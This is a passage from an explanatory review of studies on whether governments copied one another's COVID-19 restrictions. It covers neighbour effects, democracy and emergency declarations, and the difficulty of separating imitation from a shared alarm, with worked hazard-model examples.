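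Governments also took account of conditions at home. Densely populated countries, where the virus could spread more easily, acted sooner, and countries with more hospital beds, which could cope with more patients, acted later. We would expect both patterns if governments were weighing their own risks. Sebhatu and colleagues claim that national needs were not the main predictor of how quickly countries acted, and they acknowledge population density as an exception, but not hospital beds.

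### Why democracies were slower but more responsive

Sebhatu and colleagues measured democracy with an index from the Varieties of Democracy project, which asks country experts to rate things like how clean elections are and how free people are to speak and organise. The average score in the sample was 83 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 9. More democratic countries adopted measures more slowly, as expected, but the evidence for this is thin. The upper end of the interval is 0.999, just below the value of 1 that would mean no association. A ten-point difference in democracy would slow adoption by just 1% at that end of the interval and by more than 70% at the lower end. The pattern may also be limited to the OECD, since *Precaution and Proportionality in Pandemic Politics*, a study of school closures in 173 countries, found that more democratic countries closed schools faster and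 that domestic cases did predict timing.

Sebhatu and colleagues had not expected their other finding about democracy, which was that neighbours' decisions mattered more in more democratic countries. They found it by adding an interaction to the model, a term that lets the ratio for adoption density vary with a country's democracy score. In this version the printed ratio for adoption density falls from 1.32 to 0.471, which looks as though neighbours now discouraged adoption. But 0.471 applies only to a country with a democracy score of zero, and the sample contains no such country. For a country with score D, the ratio for each additional adopter is

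0.471 × 1.013^D

which comes to about 1.2 at a score of 74, one standard deviation below the average. It is about 1.4 at the average of 83 and 1.5 at 92, one standard deviation above.

The formula is less believable at low scores. Below about 58 it gives a ratio under 1, which would mean that each adoption in the region made a government slightly less likely to act. There is no obvious reason for this, and it is more likely a side effect of fitting one smooth trend to a sample in which nearly every country scores high.

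The ratios describe how strongly a government responds to each new adopter, but how quickly it is likely to act also depends on its starting point. The model gives the following relative daily chances of adoption for two governments that differ only in their democracy scores, 74 and 92. A value of 1 is the chance for the less democratic government before anyone in the region has acted.

| Adopters in the region | Government scoring 74 | Government scoring 92 |
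|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

When no other country in the region has adopted, the more democratic government is about a tenth as likely as the less democratic one to act on a given day. After nine others have adopted, its chance has risen about fiftyfold and the less democratic government's sixfold, so it has almost caught up. "More responsive" refers to this steeper rise, and the more democratic government remains the less likely of the two to adopt throughout. Only in Northern Europe can a government have nine others in its region to follow. In Eastern Europe and the Americas the maximum is three, and the model predicts a large gap there even after every other country in the region has acted.

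Several explanations would fit this pattern. A government that needs the consent of parliament, courts and the public may find it easier to get once other democracies have acted, because their decisions show that the measure is acceptable. Opposition parties and a free press can also use a neighbour's closure to criticise a government that has not acted. Alternatively, democracy may not be the cause. If something else delayed the more democratic countries and they then rushed to act in mid-March, when adoption density was high everywhere, the model could produce the same interaction.

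### Results by measure and other checks

The pooled model could hide differences between measures, so Sebhatu and colleagues also analysed the five separately. Higher adoption density predicted faster adoption of all five. Democracy slowed the closing of schools and workplaces but had no clear association with the other three measures, so those two closures account for most of democracy's overall result. The separate estimates are much less precise than the pooled ones because the 138 adoptions average fewer than 30 per measure. They are too uncertain to show, for example, whether governments copied one another more on restricting movement than on closing schools, as they would have if they mainly wanted proof that a measure was feasible.

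Sebhatu and colleagues got nearly identical results when they counted official recommendations as adoption, along with compulsory measures. When they counted only recommendations, the associations with adoption density and democracy were smaller but remained statistically significant. To check whether a few unusual countries accounted for the democracy results, they replaced the most extreme scores with less extreme ones, which mainly affects countries such as Turkey and Hungary, and the associations became stronger. They also wanted to test whether experience of SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, had made governments act faster, but only one country in the sample, Canada, had recorded more than 100 cases.

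When Sebhatu and colleagues replaced the regional count of adopters with a count for the whole OECD, the results were similar but weaker. A lower ratio per adopter is expected anyway, because there are many more adopters to count, so this is weak evidence that governments looked mainly to countries nearby. If six more adopters in a region multiply the daily chance of adoption by 1.32⁶, or about 5.3, then 35 more adopters across the OECD would produce the same total change with a ratio of only 1.05 each. A fairer test would check whether the regional count still mattered with both counts in the same model. Sebhatu and colleagues did not report such a model, because the two counts rise together too closely.

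Calendar dates create a similar problem. The Cox model starts each country's clock at its first case, so it compares governments that are the same number of days past that case, whatever the date. Suppose a country reported its first case on 2 March and closed its schools on 12 March, its tenth day. The model compares it with other countries on their tenth day, which for a country whose first case came on 31 January was 10 February, when hardly any government had closed anything. The first country had several neighbours that had already closed their schools and the second had none, so the comparison counts as evidence that neighbours matter. But the news was also far more alarming on 12 March than on 10 February, and shared alarm could produce the same result.

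To deal with this, Sebhatu and colleagues added a period effect, a variable that changes from 0 to 1 on 11 March, the date of the WHO's pandemic declaration. If the declaration had caused the rush of adoptions, this variable should have accounted for much of the apparent influence of neighbours. They report that the main results did not change, but they left the period effect out of the published model because it was collinear with several other variables, including their measures of adoption. This means the variables moved together too closely for the model to separate their influences reliably.

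The same collinearity limits how reassuring the check can be. Most adoptions came after 11 March, as did most days with high adoption density, so few days could help separate the effect of the date from that of adoption density. A single switch also treats 12 March and 25 March as equally alarming, although the news worsened almost daily. Adoption density could keep rising through the month, so it could pick up any growth in alarm that the switch missed. A separate variable for each date, or a clock that ran on calendar days, would have been a more demanding test.

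### What the authors claimed about copying and timing

In the PNAS article, Sebhatu and colleagues write that government policies were "strongly driven" by policies in other countries, and call this mimicry. The model supports only the narrower claim that governments adopted policies faster where more countries in the region had already adopted them. It has no measure of whether closures elsewhere were working, so it cannot distinguish imitation from learning. Learning is still unlikely, mainly because most governments acted before results from Europe could have arrived. Sebhatu and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether learning, emulation or coercion was at work, and suggest that data on social networks could help.

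The researchers also say that their paper "cannot judge" the best adoption date for any country. They say only that if governments were copying others instead of responding to their own circumstances, some may have closed too early and others too late. But a government can copy its neighbour and still close at a good time, particularly if the virus is about to cross the border.

Public accounts of the study were less cautious. In a statement from Linköping University (2020), where two of the four authors worked, Karl Wennberg said that decisions had little or no connection with standard indicators such as cases, deaths and intensive-care capacity. The published model includes hospital beds, not intensive-care capacity, and beds did predict timing. The university also said that politicians in more democratic countries were more likely to decide as their neighbours did "without further analysis".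 The study has no data on how much analysis any government carried out, so a cabinet that spent days examining its neighbour's decision could look the same in the data as one that copied it overnight.

The Stockholm article also goes beyond the sample by contrasting the democracies with "autocratic countries such as China, Hungary and Poland", although China is not in the OECD and so the model has no data on it. But the article also says that governments may have had reasons to copy, including the search for information and the fear of falling behind.

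Sebhatu and colleagues expected governments to follow one another in lifting restrictions too. They warned that countries doing so could reopen at the wrong time for their own epidemics, just as they might have closed at the wrong time. They invited other researchers to extend their data to test this expectation.

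## What later studies found in other countries and periods

Sebhatu and colleagues covered 36 similar countries over eleven weeks, and their model could not fully separate a government's response to its neighbours from its response to worsening news. Later researchers studied more countries, other measures and longer periods, but not all of them recorded what other governments were doing. A study that compares only domestic conditions can show that elections or hospital capacity affected a government's timing, but it can't rule out that neighbours did too.

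### Whom governments followed worldwide

Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2020), in *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*, used daily data from 2020 to study how social distancing measures spread around the world. They found that governments followed their geographic neighbours, countries with similar political systems and countries with related languages.

Two of the three authors, Givens and Mistur, then asked in *The Sincerest Form of Flattery* (2020) whether nationalist governments followed one another. There were signs that some nationalist leaders saw each other as peers, even though nationalists define themselves against outsiders and may seem unlikely to copy foreign governments. In March 2020, for example, President Trump banned travel from 26 European countries but exempted Britain and praised its response, although Britain had more cases than many of the countries on the list.

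The nationalism scores came from the Varieties of Democracy project, whose experts rate how far each government uses nationalism to justify its rule. For each country and day from 1 January to 13 July 2020, Givens and Mistur calculated how strict its nationalist peers had been on average the day before, giving more weight to countries with similar scores and leaving out those with below-average scores. They then tested whether this average predicted the country's own score on the stringency index. They did the same for neighbours, trading partners, countries with similar levels of democracy and countries with similar languages.

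When nationalist peers were the only peers in the model, their coefficient was 0.184. It fell to 0.066 when Givens and Mistur added the other kinds of peer, though part of the fall may be because the sample shrank from 118 countries to 77. Geographic neighbours had a coefficient of 0.59 in this second model, but the two can't be compared directly because the averages use different weights. Both were statistically significant, while the coefficients for trade, democracy and language were not. If the neighbours' average runs from 0 to 100, like the stringency index, a ten-point rise among neighbours was associated with a rise of about six points at home. But the scale is unclear, because the paper's summary statistics list a neighbours' average that runs from 0 to 12.

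How the model treats time is a bigger problem. It has country fixed effects, so it compares each country with itself on other days and ignores permanent differences between countries. It has no day fixed effects, which would compare each country with the rest of the world on the same day. Between January and July 2020, most countries went from almost no restrictions to strict ones and then relaxed some of them, so Belgium was strict when France was, but also when Peru was. Without day fixed effects, this worldwide rise and fall can appear in the results as peer influence. Givens and Mistur acknowledge that changes in official health advice or public pressure could bias their results, and that they cannot tell from their data who followed whom.

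Nationalist governments may also have adopted similar policies because they held similar views. Several played down the virus at first, and all of them could have tightened restrictions later for the same reasons without watching one another.

Givens and Mistur go further and conclude that governments were imitating their neighbours instead of responding to health statistics, because domestic cases were not significant in the full model. But that model lets the effect of cases vary with income, age and other national characteristics, so the coefficient for cases applies only to a country that scores zero on all of them. A zero on the logarithm of income per head, for example, would mean an income of one dollar a year. No such country exists, so the result is little evidence of whether real governments responded to their own cases.

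### States of emergency

A state of emergency gives a government extra powers, usually for a limited time. In *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020) studied emergency declarations in 180 countries up to 12 June 2020. Lundgren said in a university press release, carried by the German science news service idw, that governments had declared about as many emergencies in those months as in the whole previous decade. Declarations were especially common in Latin America, southern Europe and parts of Africa.

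Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when many others in their region were doing so at about the same time. Lundgren and colleagues suggest that this made declaring one less politically risky, since emergency powers look less alarming when neighbouring governments have taken them too. This is a form of copying to avoid blame. Domestic conditions also mattered, including democratic institutions and pandemic preparedness.

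Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different*, explain the same declarations without reference to neighbours. They scored constitutions on an index from 0 to 1 for how much extra power an emergency gives the government, such as the power to dissolve parliament or censor the media. Governments that stood to gain more power were more likely to declare an emergency. An increase of 0.1 on the index was associated with about 2.3 times the odds of a declaration on a given day.

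The two explanations are compatible, but each could account for some of the evidence for the other. Countries in the same region often share a legal history, and if their constitutions grant similar emergency powers, their governments might declare emergencies at about the same time without copying each other. A government whose neighbours have strong emergency powers may also have seen more of them declare emergencies, so some of the apparent effect of its own constitution could be imitation. A model would have to include both the constitution and the neighbours' declarations to separate the two effects.

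Bjørnskov and Voigt's own estimates also contradict their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. In their main model, the daily odds of a declaration roughly doubled when recorded infections doubled, and the result was clearly significant. Some of that association may reflect the sudden rush of declarations in March, because the model controls for time only with a smooth trend.

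Emergency declarations are a poor guide to when lockdowns began. Italy declared an emergency on 31 January, more than five weeks before its national lockdown. India locked down by executive decree and never declared an emergency. Among democracies whose governments had weak decree powers, 79% declared an emergency. Among those with strong decree powers, the share was 60% if an emergency would give the government large extra powers and 41% if it would not. A government that copied its neighbour's lockdown without declaring an emergency could therefore appear in these data not to have followed its neighbour.

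### Globalisation and school closures

Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues found that more globalised countries closed schools sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in an index of economic, social and political ties to other countries raised the adoption rate by 74% (95% interval 34% to 124%). Better epidemic preparedness lowered the rate by 36%.

The first result would fit with well-connected governments learning sooner what others were doing and copying it. But the model doesn't include the number of other countries that had already closed their schools, so it doesn't test whether those closures influenced other governments. Globalised countries also receive more travellers, so they had reason to expect more imported infections. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues suggest WHO influence as another explanation, but note that school closure was not one of the organisation's priorities. A WHO report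 on China's outbreak had recommended only that countries with imported cases consider closing schools.

Their model does include one tie to Italy, the value of a country's imports from Italy relative to the size of its economy. If governments were following Italy, those with closer ties might have acted sooner. Those that imported more did in two of the three versions of the model, but the hazard ratio rounds to 1.00. Trade is a crude measure of whose news a government follows, so this is only weak evidence against Italy's influence.

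Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues also treat the rising speed of adoption as a sign of global diffusion. They estimate that the daily rate of closure among countries that had not yet acted almost tripled between 10 and 17 March. Imitation could cause that, because each closure would make the next more likely, but so could alarm that grew daily.

The result for preparedness is easier to interpret, because a country with a good plan and the staff to carry it out has other options, such as testing people and tracing their contacts, and can wait before closing schools. This fits the finding by Sebhatu and colleagues that countries with more hospital beds acted later. Governments seem to have considered how well they could cope, even if they also imitated one another.

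### Domestic causes

Siedschlag and Yan (2020), in *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reached a similar conclusion about capacity. Using data for 124 countries, they measured the time from a country's first case to its first domestic restriction. Governments acted sooner if they had weaker health systems, older populations or more cases per head.

Cases mattered much less than the date, however. Siedschlag and Yan's estimates imply that the daily chance of a first restriction was about eight times higher after the WHO's pandemic declaration of 11 March. Cases per head would have had to grow about 2,000-fold to raise it as much, although the estimate for cases is imprecise. They attribute the change to the WHO, but it could also reflect imitation or growing alarm, because other countries were bringing in restrictions on the same days and the model has no variable for them. Like the model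 of Sebhatu and colleagues, theirs leaves out governments that acted before their first case, and only 90 of the 124 countries remain.

In *The ‘Great Lockdown’ and its Determinants*, Ferraresi, Kotsogiannis and colleagues compared 132 countries up to 20 April 2020, counting days from each country's tenth case. Restrictions were weaker in countries that were poorer, less politically stable or had more layers of government. They were stricter where an election was due the following year, perhaps because leaders wanted voters to see them protecting public health. The paper contradicts itself on trade, since its results section describes open economies as less strict but its conclusion describes closed economies that way.

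Unlike Givens and Mistur, Ferraresi and colleagues included day fixed effects. These remove influences common to all countries on a given day, including shared alarm and any imitation of a worldwide trend. The results therefore explain why some governments were stricter than others on a given date, but not why so many acted in the same fortnight. Ferraresi and colleagues, like Siedschlag and Yan, did not measure what neighbouring governments were doing, so neither study is evidence against imitation.

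### American states, African countries and borders

The most direct evidence against a neighbour effect comes from the United States. Elhadad and Sommer (2022), in *Policy diffusion in federal systems during a state of emergency*, studied the 42 states that ordered a statewide lockdown, from California on 19 March to Missouri and South Carolina on 6 April. The speed of neighbouring states' action did not significantly predict how quickly a state acted, and neither did deaths or cases. States with popular governors, Democratic governors or higher approval of President Trump acted significantly sooner. Elhadad and Sommer had expected states with higher approval of Trump to act later, and suggest that people who approved of him were more willing to trust federal advice to slow the spread.

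The finding of no neighbour effect is not very secure. The full model has twelve predictors for 42 states, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. It also leaves out the eight states that never ordered a statewide lockdown. Six of them (North Dakota, South Dakota, Nebraska, Iowa, Wyoming and Utah) form a continuous block, and the other two, Oklahoma and Arkansas, border each other. These states may cluster because they are similarly rural and conservative rather than because their governors watched one another, but dropping them removes the clearest geographic pattern in the data. Elhadad and Sommer also note that Adolph and colleagues (2021) found that neighbouring states influenced one another's social distancing policies.

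The approval ratings behind the strong result for governors' popularity date from the pandemic, so some governors may have become popular because they locked down early.

Even a well-supported finding about American states might not apply to countries. Governors share a president, national news media and federal health agencies, so they may have had less to learn from neighboring states than national governments had to learn from each other.

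Murray and Rutland (2022), in *Prioritizing public health*, examined stay-at-home orders in Africa. These orders were stricter than school closures, and governments had more reason to want proof that they could work. Forty-one of Africa's 54 countries issued one in the first months of the pandemic, 25 of them between 18 and 30 March. Murray and Rutland conclude that medical factors and factors outside the country influenced these decisions, while political factors had a limited role.

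"Factors outside the country" covers two variables. One is the share of bordering countries that already had an order, which directly measures what neighbours were doing. The other is an S-shaped time trend, which Murray and Rutland interpret as governments learning from one another, although shared alarm could produce the same curve. Their conclusion therefore supports a neighbour effect only to the extent that it rests on the border variable. Medical factors, including the number of cases per doctor, were also important, which is evidence against the idea that these governments ignored their own epidemics.

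Saam and colleagues considered school closures weaker evidence of diffusion than border closures, but they did not estimate whether one country's border closure made another's more likely. Siedschlag and Yan note that most countries had restricted international travel, mainly flights to and from China, or begun information campaigns before their first case. Because the early flight restrictions mainly targeted China, similar timing alone would not show that governments were copying each other. Most of the other studies leave out travel restrictions or combine them with other measures in a single index. Givens and Mistur reran their analysis without border closures, which nationalist governments might favour anyway, and nationalist peers still predicted a country's policies.

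### Tightening spread, but relaxing did not

The data in most of these studies end by the summer of 2020. In *Decision-Making in the Dark*, Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025) followed the OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022, through several waves of infection. They could therefore test Sebhatu and colleagues' prediction that governments would also follow one another in lifting restrictions.

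A later study used spatial econometrics, a set of methods for estimating how nearby places affect one another. It compared each country's stringency index on a given day with what neighbouring countries had done in the preceding days, while accounting for the country's own epidemic. Governments tended to tighten restrictions after their neighbours did, but there was no discernible effect when neighbours relaxed theirs.

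Curini reports the size of the effects in *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an article for the European Center for Austrian Economics Foundation, a free-market think tank. An increase of one standard deviation in domestic deaths per million went with a modest rise in the stringency index, and an equivalent increase in neighbours' average stringency went with a rise about twice as large. Deaths lag behind the cases and hospital admissions that governments also watch, so this doesn't mean that governments gave their neighbours' policies twice as much weight as their own epidemics.

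Over these two years, unlike in March 2020, governments could have learned from how earlier measures had turned out. Curini reports that they nevertheless followed the countries closest to them rather than those that had contained the virus best, which favours imitation over learning. The finding is weaker evidence against the possibility that governments were responding to the epidemic next door. Curini describes controls for infections and deaths at home, but a neighbour's new restrictions may also be a sign that a wave of infection is about to cross the border.

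The asymmetry can keep restrictions in place for longer than either country's epidemic would. Suppose two neighbouring countries have outbreaks, one in October and the other in December. The first tightens its restrictions in October, and the second follows although it has few cases. The first relaxes in November but the second does not, so the second has restrictions in a month when neither country has an outbreak. Curini and colleagues suggest that governments may have lifted some measures too late for this reason.

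ECAEF's article gives three possible causes. The first is that restrictions created groups with an interest in keeping them. Special pandemic committees existed only as long as the emergency did, some virologists had become public figures, and certain businesses benefited from emergency spending. The second is that governments and the public overestimated the risk of lifting restrictions and underestimated the harm of keeping them. Many people assumed, for example, that remote lessons could adequately replace school. The third is that leaders who had defended strict measures feared looking inconsistent or incompetent if they reversed them.

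All three explanations are plausible, but Curini doesn't describe testing any of them. Daily data on restrictions and infections can show that relaxing did not spread, but not why. If pandemic committees were responsible, countries without them should have been more willing to follow a neighbour's reopening. If leaders feared looking inconsistent, a new government with no past decisions to defend should have found it easier to relax. If misjudged risks were the cause, opinion surveys should show more fear of reopening in the countries that did not follow.

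Some evidence from outside the pandemic suggests that governments are generally less inclined to copy a reversal than a new policy. An analysis of business regulation published by the economics site VoxEU found that governments were more likely to ease rules for companies when neighbouring countries had done so, but no more likely to undo such reforms when neighbours undid theirs. Because the reforms that spread in this case loosened rules, the asymmetry may come less from a preference for strictness than from the difference between starting a policy and abandoning it. This fits the third cause better than the first two.

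This difference between closing and reopening also bears on why governments copied each other. A government that treats its neighbour's decisions as information should follow both kinds, since a decision to reopen is as informative as a decision to close. Fear of blame explains the difference better. A minister who keeps schools open while every neighbour closes them risks blame if deaths rise, but one who reopens alongside the neighbours can still be blamed for deaths at home. The difference could also arise if news of a new wave alarmed several governments at once and each then relaxed restrictions as its own outbreak faded. Governments may also have followed one another in relaxing, but too slowly for a model based on the preceding days to detect, because they usually lifted restrictions in stages.

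Curini and colleagues found that imitation was stronger in countries with weaker institutions. Curini attributes this to governments with capable administrations and good hospitals being more confident that they could manage a mistake. In the winter of 2020–21, for example, Switzerland reopened its ski resorts, while neighbouring Italy kept its resorts closed for fear that it could not handle a surge in infections.

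This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Sebhatu and colleagues that more democratic OECD countries responded more to their neighbours, since the strongest democracies in the OECD also tend to have the strongest institutions. Both findings could be true if well-run democracies waited for others to act first in March 2020 and relied on their own judgement later. But the earlier result came from a single wave and may only reflect late adopters catching up. The longer study covers many more policy changes, so it is probably the better guide to which governments imitate most.

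### How the studies compare

Six of the ten studies in the table measured what other governments had done. Four of these found that governments followed their peers, one did not, and the African study is ambiguous. But published research on policy diffusion usually reports that it occurred. *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science*, a review of public health research, found evidence of diffusion in 34 of 39 articles. Diffusion may be that common, but researchers may also be less likely to write up studies that find no diffusion, and journals less likely to publish them. Two of the four positive studies also share authors and a research design, so the four results are not fully independent.

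| Study | Sample | Measure | Definition of peer | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistur and colleagues | Countries worldwide, 2020 | Social distancing policies | Neighbours; similar politics; related languages | Governments followed all three |
| Givens and Mistur | 77 countries in the full model, January to July 2020 | Stringency index | Similarly nationalist governments; neighbours; three other kinds | Nationalist peers and neighbours significant, but no day fixed effects |
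| Lundgren and colleagues | 180 countries, January to June 2020 | State of emergency | Countries in the same region | More likely when many in the region declared |
| Bjørnskov and Voigt | 158 countries, to May 2020 | State of emergency | None | More likely where it brought more power, and as infections rose |
| Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues | Up to 143 countries in the models, to June 2020 | National school closure | None; index of globalisation | Globalised countries faster, prepared countries slower |
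| Siedschlag and Yan | 124 countries, 90 in the model of first restrictions | First domestic restriction | None | Faster with more cases, weaker health systems and older populations, and after 11 March |
| Ferraresi and colleagues | 132 countries, to April 2020 | Stringency index | None | Stricter in richer, more stable and more centralised countries |
| Elhadad and Sommer | 42 US states, March and April 2020 | Statewide lockdown | Neighbouring states | No significant neighbour effect; politics mattered |
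| Murray and Rutland | 54 African countries, January to June 2020 | Stay-at-home order | Bordering countries, alongside a time trend | Medical and external factors mattered; neighbour effect unclear |
| Curini and colleagues | OECD countries, January 2020 to March 2022 | Stringency index | Neighbouring countries | Tightening spread, relaxing did not |

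## Whether a common alarm explains the timing

Most of the evidence that governments imitated one another in March 2020 is that a government was more likely to adopt a measure once others had adopted it. Imitation would produce that association, but so would a common alarm. If frightening news reaches every government and stays frightening, many act within days, and those that have not yet acted are readier to act than they were before the news. The number of past adopters and the readiness of the remaining governments then rise together, although neither affects the other.

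Suppose that each government that has not yet locked down has the same chance, a(t), of doing so on day t, and that this chance depends only on how alarming the news is that day. The number of governments that have already locked down, N(t), does not affect a(t), but it is a running total, so it rises over time. If a(t) also rises over time, then in a hazard model that includes N(t) but omits a(t), the effect of the news will appear to be an effect of earlier lockdowns.

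Sebhatu and colleagues considered whether all countries had simply faced the same threat, and called this "at best, a partial answer" because a country's exposure, demography and hospital capacity mostly predicted its timing less well than its neighbours' adoptions did. This counts against the idea that each government was responding to its own epidemic, but not against a common alarm, because a government frightened by the news from Italy might act whatever its own case numbers were. Imitation and common alarm both predict a weak link between domestic cases and timing.

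### An example without imitation

Take ten countries whose governments pay no attention to one another. For 20 days each has a 2% chance per day of closing its schools. Then an alarm reaches all ten, and the chance rises to 20% per day for five days. The expected number of closures before the alarm is

10 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 3.3

and by the end of day 25 it is

10 × (1 − 0.98²⁰ × 0.8⁵) ≈ 7.8

so about three countries close their schools in the first 20 days, and four or five more do so in the last five.

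A researcher who has the closure dates but no measure of alarm could mistake the alarm's effect for imitation. On an average day before the alarm, 1.7 countries have already closed their schools, and each of the others has a 2% chance of closing them that day. On an average day after it, the figures are 5.5 countries and 20%. If the researcher attributes the tenfold rise to the 3.8 additional adopters, each one appears to multiply the daily chance by 10^(1/3.8), or about 1.8. The true multiplier is 1, because no country in this example copies another.

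The published ratio for OECD regions was 1.32. The example shows that a common alarm can produce a larger ratio without imitation, but it does not prove that the published ratio is also spurious.

Mobile phone data provide separate evidence of such an alarm. Gupta (2020) used them to track Americans' movements and found large declines before states announced stay-at-home orders, and also in states that never issued one. Gupta attributes a substantial share of the decline to people's own response to new information about the risk. News that kept people at home without an order could presumably have prompted ministers to act too. But the governors of the states without orders had access to the same news, so alarm alone does not determine how a government responds.

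### Study designs that can separate the two

The most direct remedy is to compare governments only with other governments on the same date. Calendar-day effects (also called day fixed effects) do this by giving each date its own baseline. Suppose the ten countries are split into a northern and a southern region of five each, and all three early closures happened in the north. On the first day of the alarm, two northern governments and five southern ones have yet to act. Without imitation, each has a 20% chance of acting that day, and a same-day comparison correctly shows no difference between the regions. If each closure in a region multiplied its neighbours' chances by 1.3, the northern governments would be 1.3³, or about 2.2, times as likely to act that day as the southern ones.

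Calendar-day effects remove worldwide imitation along with worldwide alarm, but they leave regional alarms in place. News of overwhelmed Italian hospitals probably frightened Austrians more than Chileans, and on any given date that difference could be mistaken for the influence of neighbours.

A Cox model controls for something like calendar-day effects only if its clock runs on calendar dates. If every country's clock starts on 1 January, an alarm on 9 March falls at the same point on each clock, and the baseline absorbs it. In the OECD study, each clock starts at the country's first case, so the alarm falls at different points. A single baseline curve cannot account for this, so the estimated effects of variables that rise with the calendar, such as adoption density, include the effect of the alarm.

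Including both regional and worldwide counts of adopters is a weaker version of a same-day comparison. The worldwide count serves as a rough measure of alarm, and the regional count is left to capture why some regions acted before others. The measure is rough because alarm can jump overnight, while the count takes days to catch up. On the first day of the alarm in the example, each government's chance of acting is already ten times higher, but the count is still about three.

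Some researchers, such as Givens and Mistur or Curini and colleagues, measure what other governments did on earlier days (lagged peers) to avoid mistaking simultaneous decisions for influence. A lag can rule out a common alarm only if the alarm fades overnight, because one that lasts can prompt both the earlier closures and the later ones. In the ten-country example, the count includes only earlier closures, and it still appears to predict new ones.

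Researchers can also examine whether an organisation's announcement sped up protective measures it did not recommend. If governments were following its advice, the announcement should have sped up only the measures it favoured, whereas general alarm should have sped up anything that looked protective.

Few studies combine these designs. Ferraresi and colleagues include calendar-day effects but no variable for what other governments did. Givens and Mistur account for peer governments' earlier policies but leave out calendar-day effects. Sebhatu and colleagues use their regional and OECD-wide counts in separate models. *Diffusion by Leadership*, by Shen and Vega, includes both a regional and a worldwide count and compares measures that the WHO favoured with measures it opposed.

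### The WHO's declaration and five measures

Shen and Vega examined whether the WHO's description of the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March had made governments act. They fitted a separate Cox model to each of five measures. They classed school closures, workplace closures and the cancellation of public events as measures that the WHO recommended, and domestic and international travel restrictions as measures that it discouraged. The WHO had advised against restricting international traffic since 10 January and continued to do so throughout the study period. Its support for the closures and cancellations was milder than "recommended" suggests, since in its February report on China's outbreak it asked countries only to plan for them.

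The models use 29 explanatory variables. One marks the five days beginning with 11 March, and others mark the five days after the United States and China adopted each measure. Two count the countries that have already adopted the measure, worldwide and in the government's region. The rest cover worldwide cases and deaths, and the country's own cases, air traffic, older population, capacity to handle epidemics and politics. The dates for school closures come from UNESCO, and those for the other measures come from the Oxford tracker.

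The results differ by measure:

| Measure | WHO's position | Faster adoption in the five days from 11 March? | Did worldwide adoptions predict adoption? | Did regional adoptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closure | Recommended | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workplace closure | Recommended | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancellation of public events | Recommended | Yes | Yes | No |
| Domestic travel restrictions | Discouraged | No detectable effect | Yes | Yes |
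| International travel bans | Discouraged | No detectable effect | Yes | Yes |

Where regional adoptions mattered, their effect was about twice that of worldwide adoptions. Travel restrictions had some of the largest coefficients for both regional and worldwide adoptions. Saam and colleagues had no such estimate for their argument about border closures. Governments restricted travel against the WHO's advice and often without a plan that called for it, so neither the WHO nor the plans can easily explain why these measures spread.

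Shen and Vega conclude that the WHO led governments to adopt the three measures it favoured, while imitation helped to spread all five. They do not claim that the WHO was the only cause of the wave, or even the main one. As evidence that governments trusted the organisation, they cite surveys in which 83% of political and other elites rated its legitimacy positively. President Trump accused the WHO of bias towards China only at the end of March, after most of the adoptions in the study.

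They had also expected the declaration to slow the adoption of travel restrictions, but it did not. They suggest three reasons. Governments have long restricted travel during epidemics. Leaders who face heavy losses would rather fail by acting than by doing nothing. And closing a border reassures the public even if officials doubt that it will slow the virus. All three are also reasons for an alarmed government to restrict travel, whether or not its neighbours have done so.

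The contrast between the two groups of measures is less firm than it looks in the table. The effect for travel may be similar in size to the effect for schools but go undetected if its estimate is imprecise. Shen and Vega do not report a test of whether the effects differ. Many countries had also banned international travel before 11 March, so those still undecided were probably the more reluctant ones. Domestic restrictions grew steadily after the declaration, and a measure that takes ten days to prepare will not show up in a five-day window.

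### Whether five days can separate the WHO from Italy

Italy's national lockdown took effect on 10 March, one day before the WHO's declaration. A five-day window starting that day would share four days with the WHO's window of 11 to 15 March. President Trump announced his ban on travel from Europe on the evening of 11 March. The models have no variable for Italy or for the travel ban's effect on other governments. Adding them might not help, because the windows overlap so much that only adoptions on a day or two at the edges could be used to separate the events' effects.

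School closures offer a slightly better test. Italy closed its schools on 5 March, so a window for that decision would end on 9 March, before the window for the WHO's declaration began. If governments had copied the school closures with little delay, the model could have distinguished that response from a response to the declaration. It still could not have separated the declaration's effect from the shock of seeing a large European democracy confine its whole population.

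Delays between decision and adoption also make the timing harder to interpret. A government whose closure took effect on 12 March may have decided on it before Tedros spoke. A government that the WHO persuaded on 11 March may have needed a week to act, which would put its closure outside the five-day window. Only 31 of the 157 countries that closed their schools, about a fifth, did so within the window, so even a perfectly measured effect there would leave most closures unexplained.

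The results for domestic travel restrictions support Shen and Vega. Italy's lockdown mainly restricted movement within the country. If governments had been reacting to Italy and not to the WHO, domestic travel restrictions should have sped up at least as much as school closures during those five days, but the models show no such rise. This would be strong evidence if governments could introduce both measures equally quickly. Shen and Vega chose all five measures partly because governments could introduce them almost immediately, but restricting domestic travel, unlike closing schools, requires police and exemptions for essential workers.

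Evidence on the other side comes from the WHO's emergency declaration of 30 January, after which adoption hardly changed. Shen and Vega infer that a clear political message can achieve more than a formal instrument. But the same organisation made both announcements, and trust in it was presumably the same. Conditions had changed by March, including the epidemic in Italy, so the March declaration may have worked only because governments were already frightened, or may have added little to their fear.

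There is also a technical limit on what a Cox model can learn from an event that affects every country on the same day. Whenever a country adopts a measure, the model compares it with all the countries still at risk at that point on the clock. The adopting country, i, contributes

exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxⱼ)

to the quantity that the model maximises, where the sum covers every country at risk, including i. On 12 March the variable for the declaration equals 1 in every country. If all the clocks show the same date, exp(β) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The worldwide count of adopters cancels in the same way.

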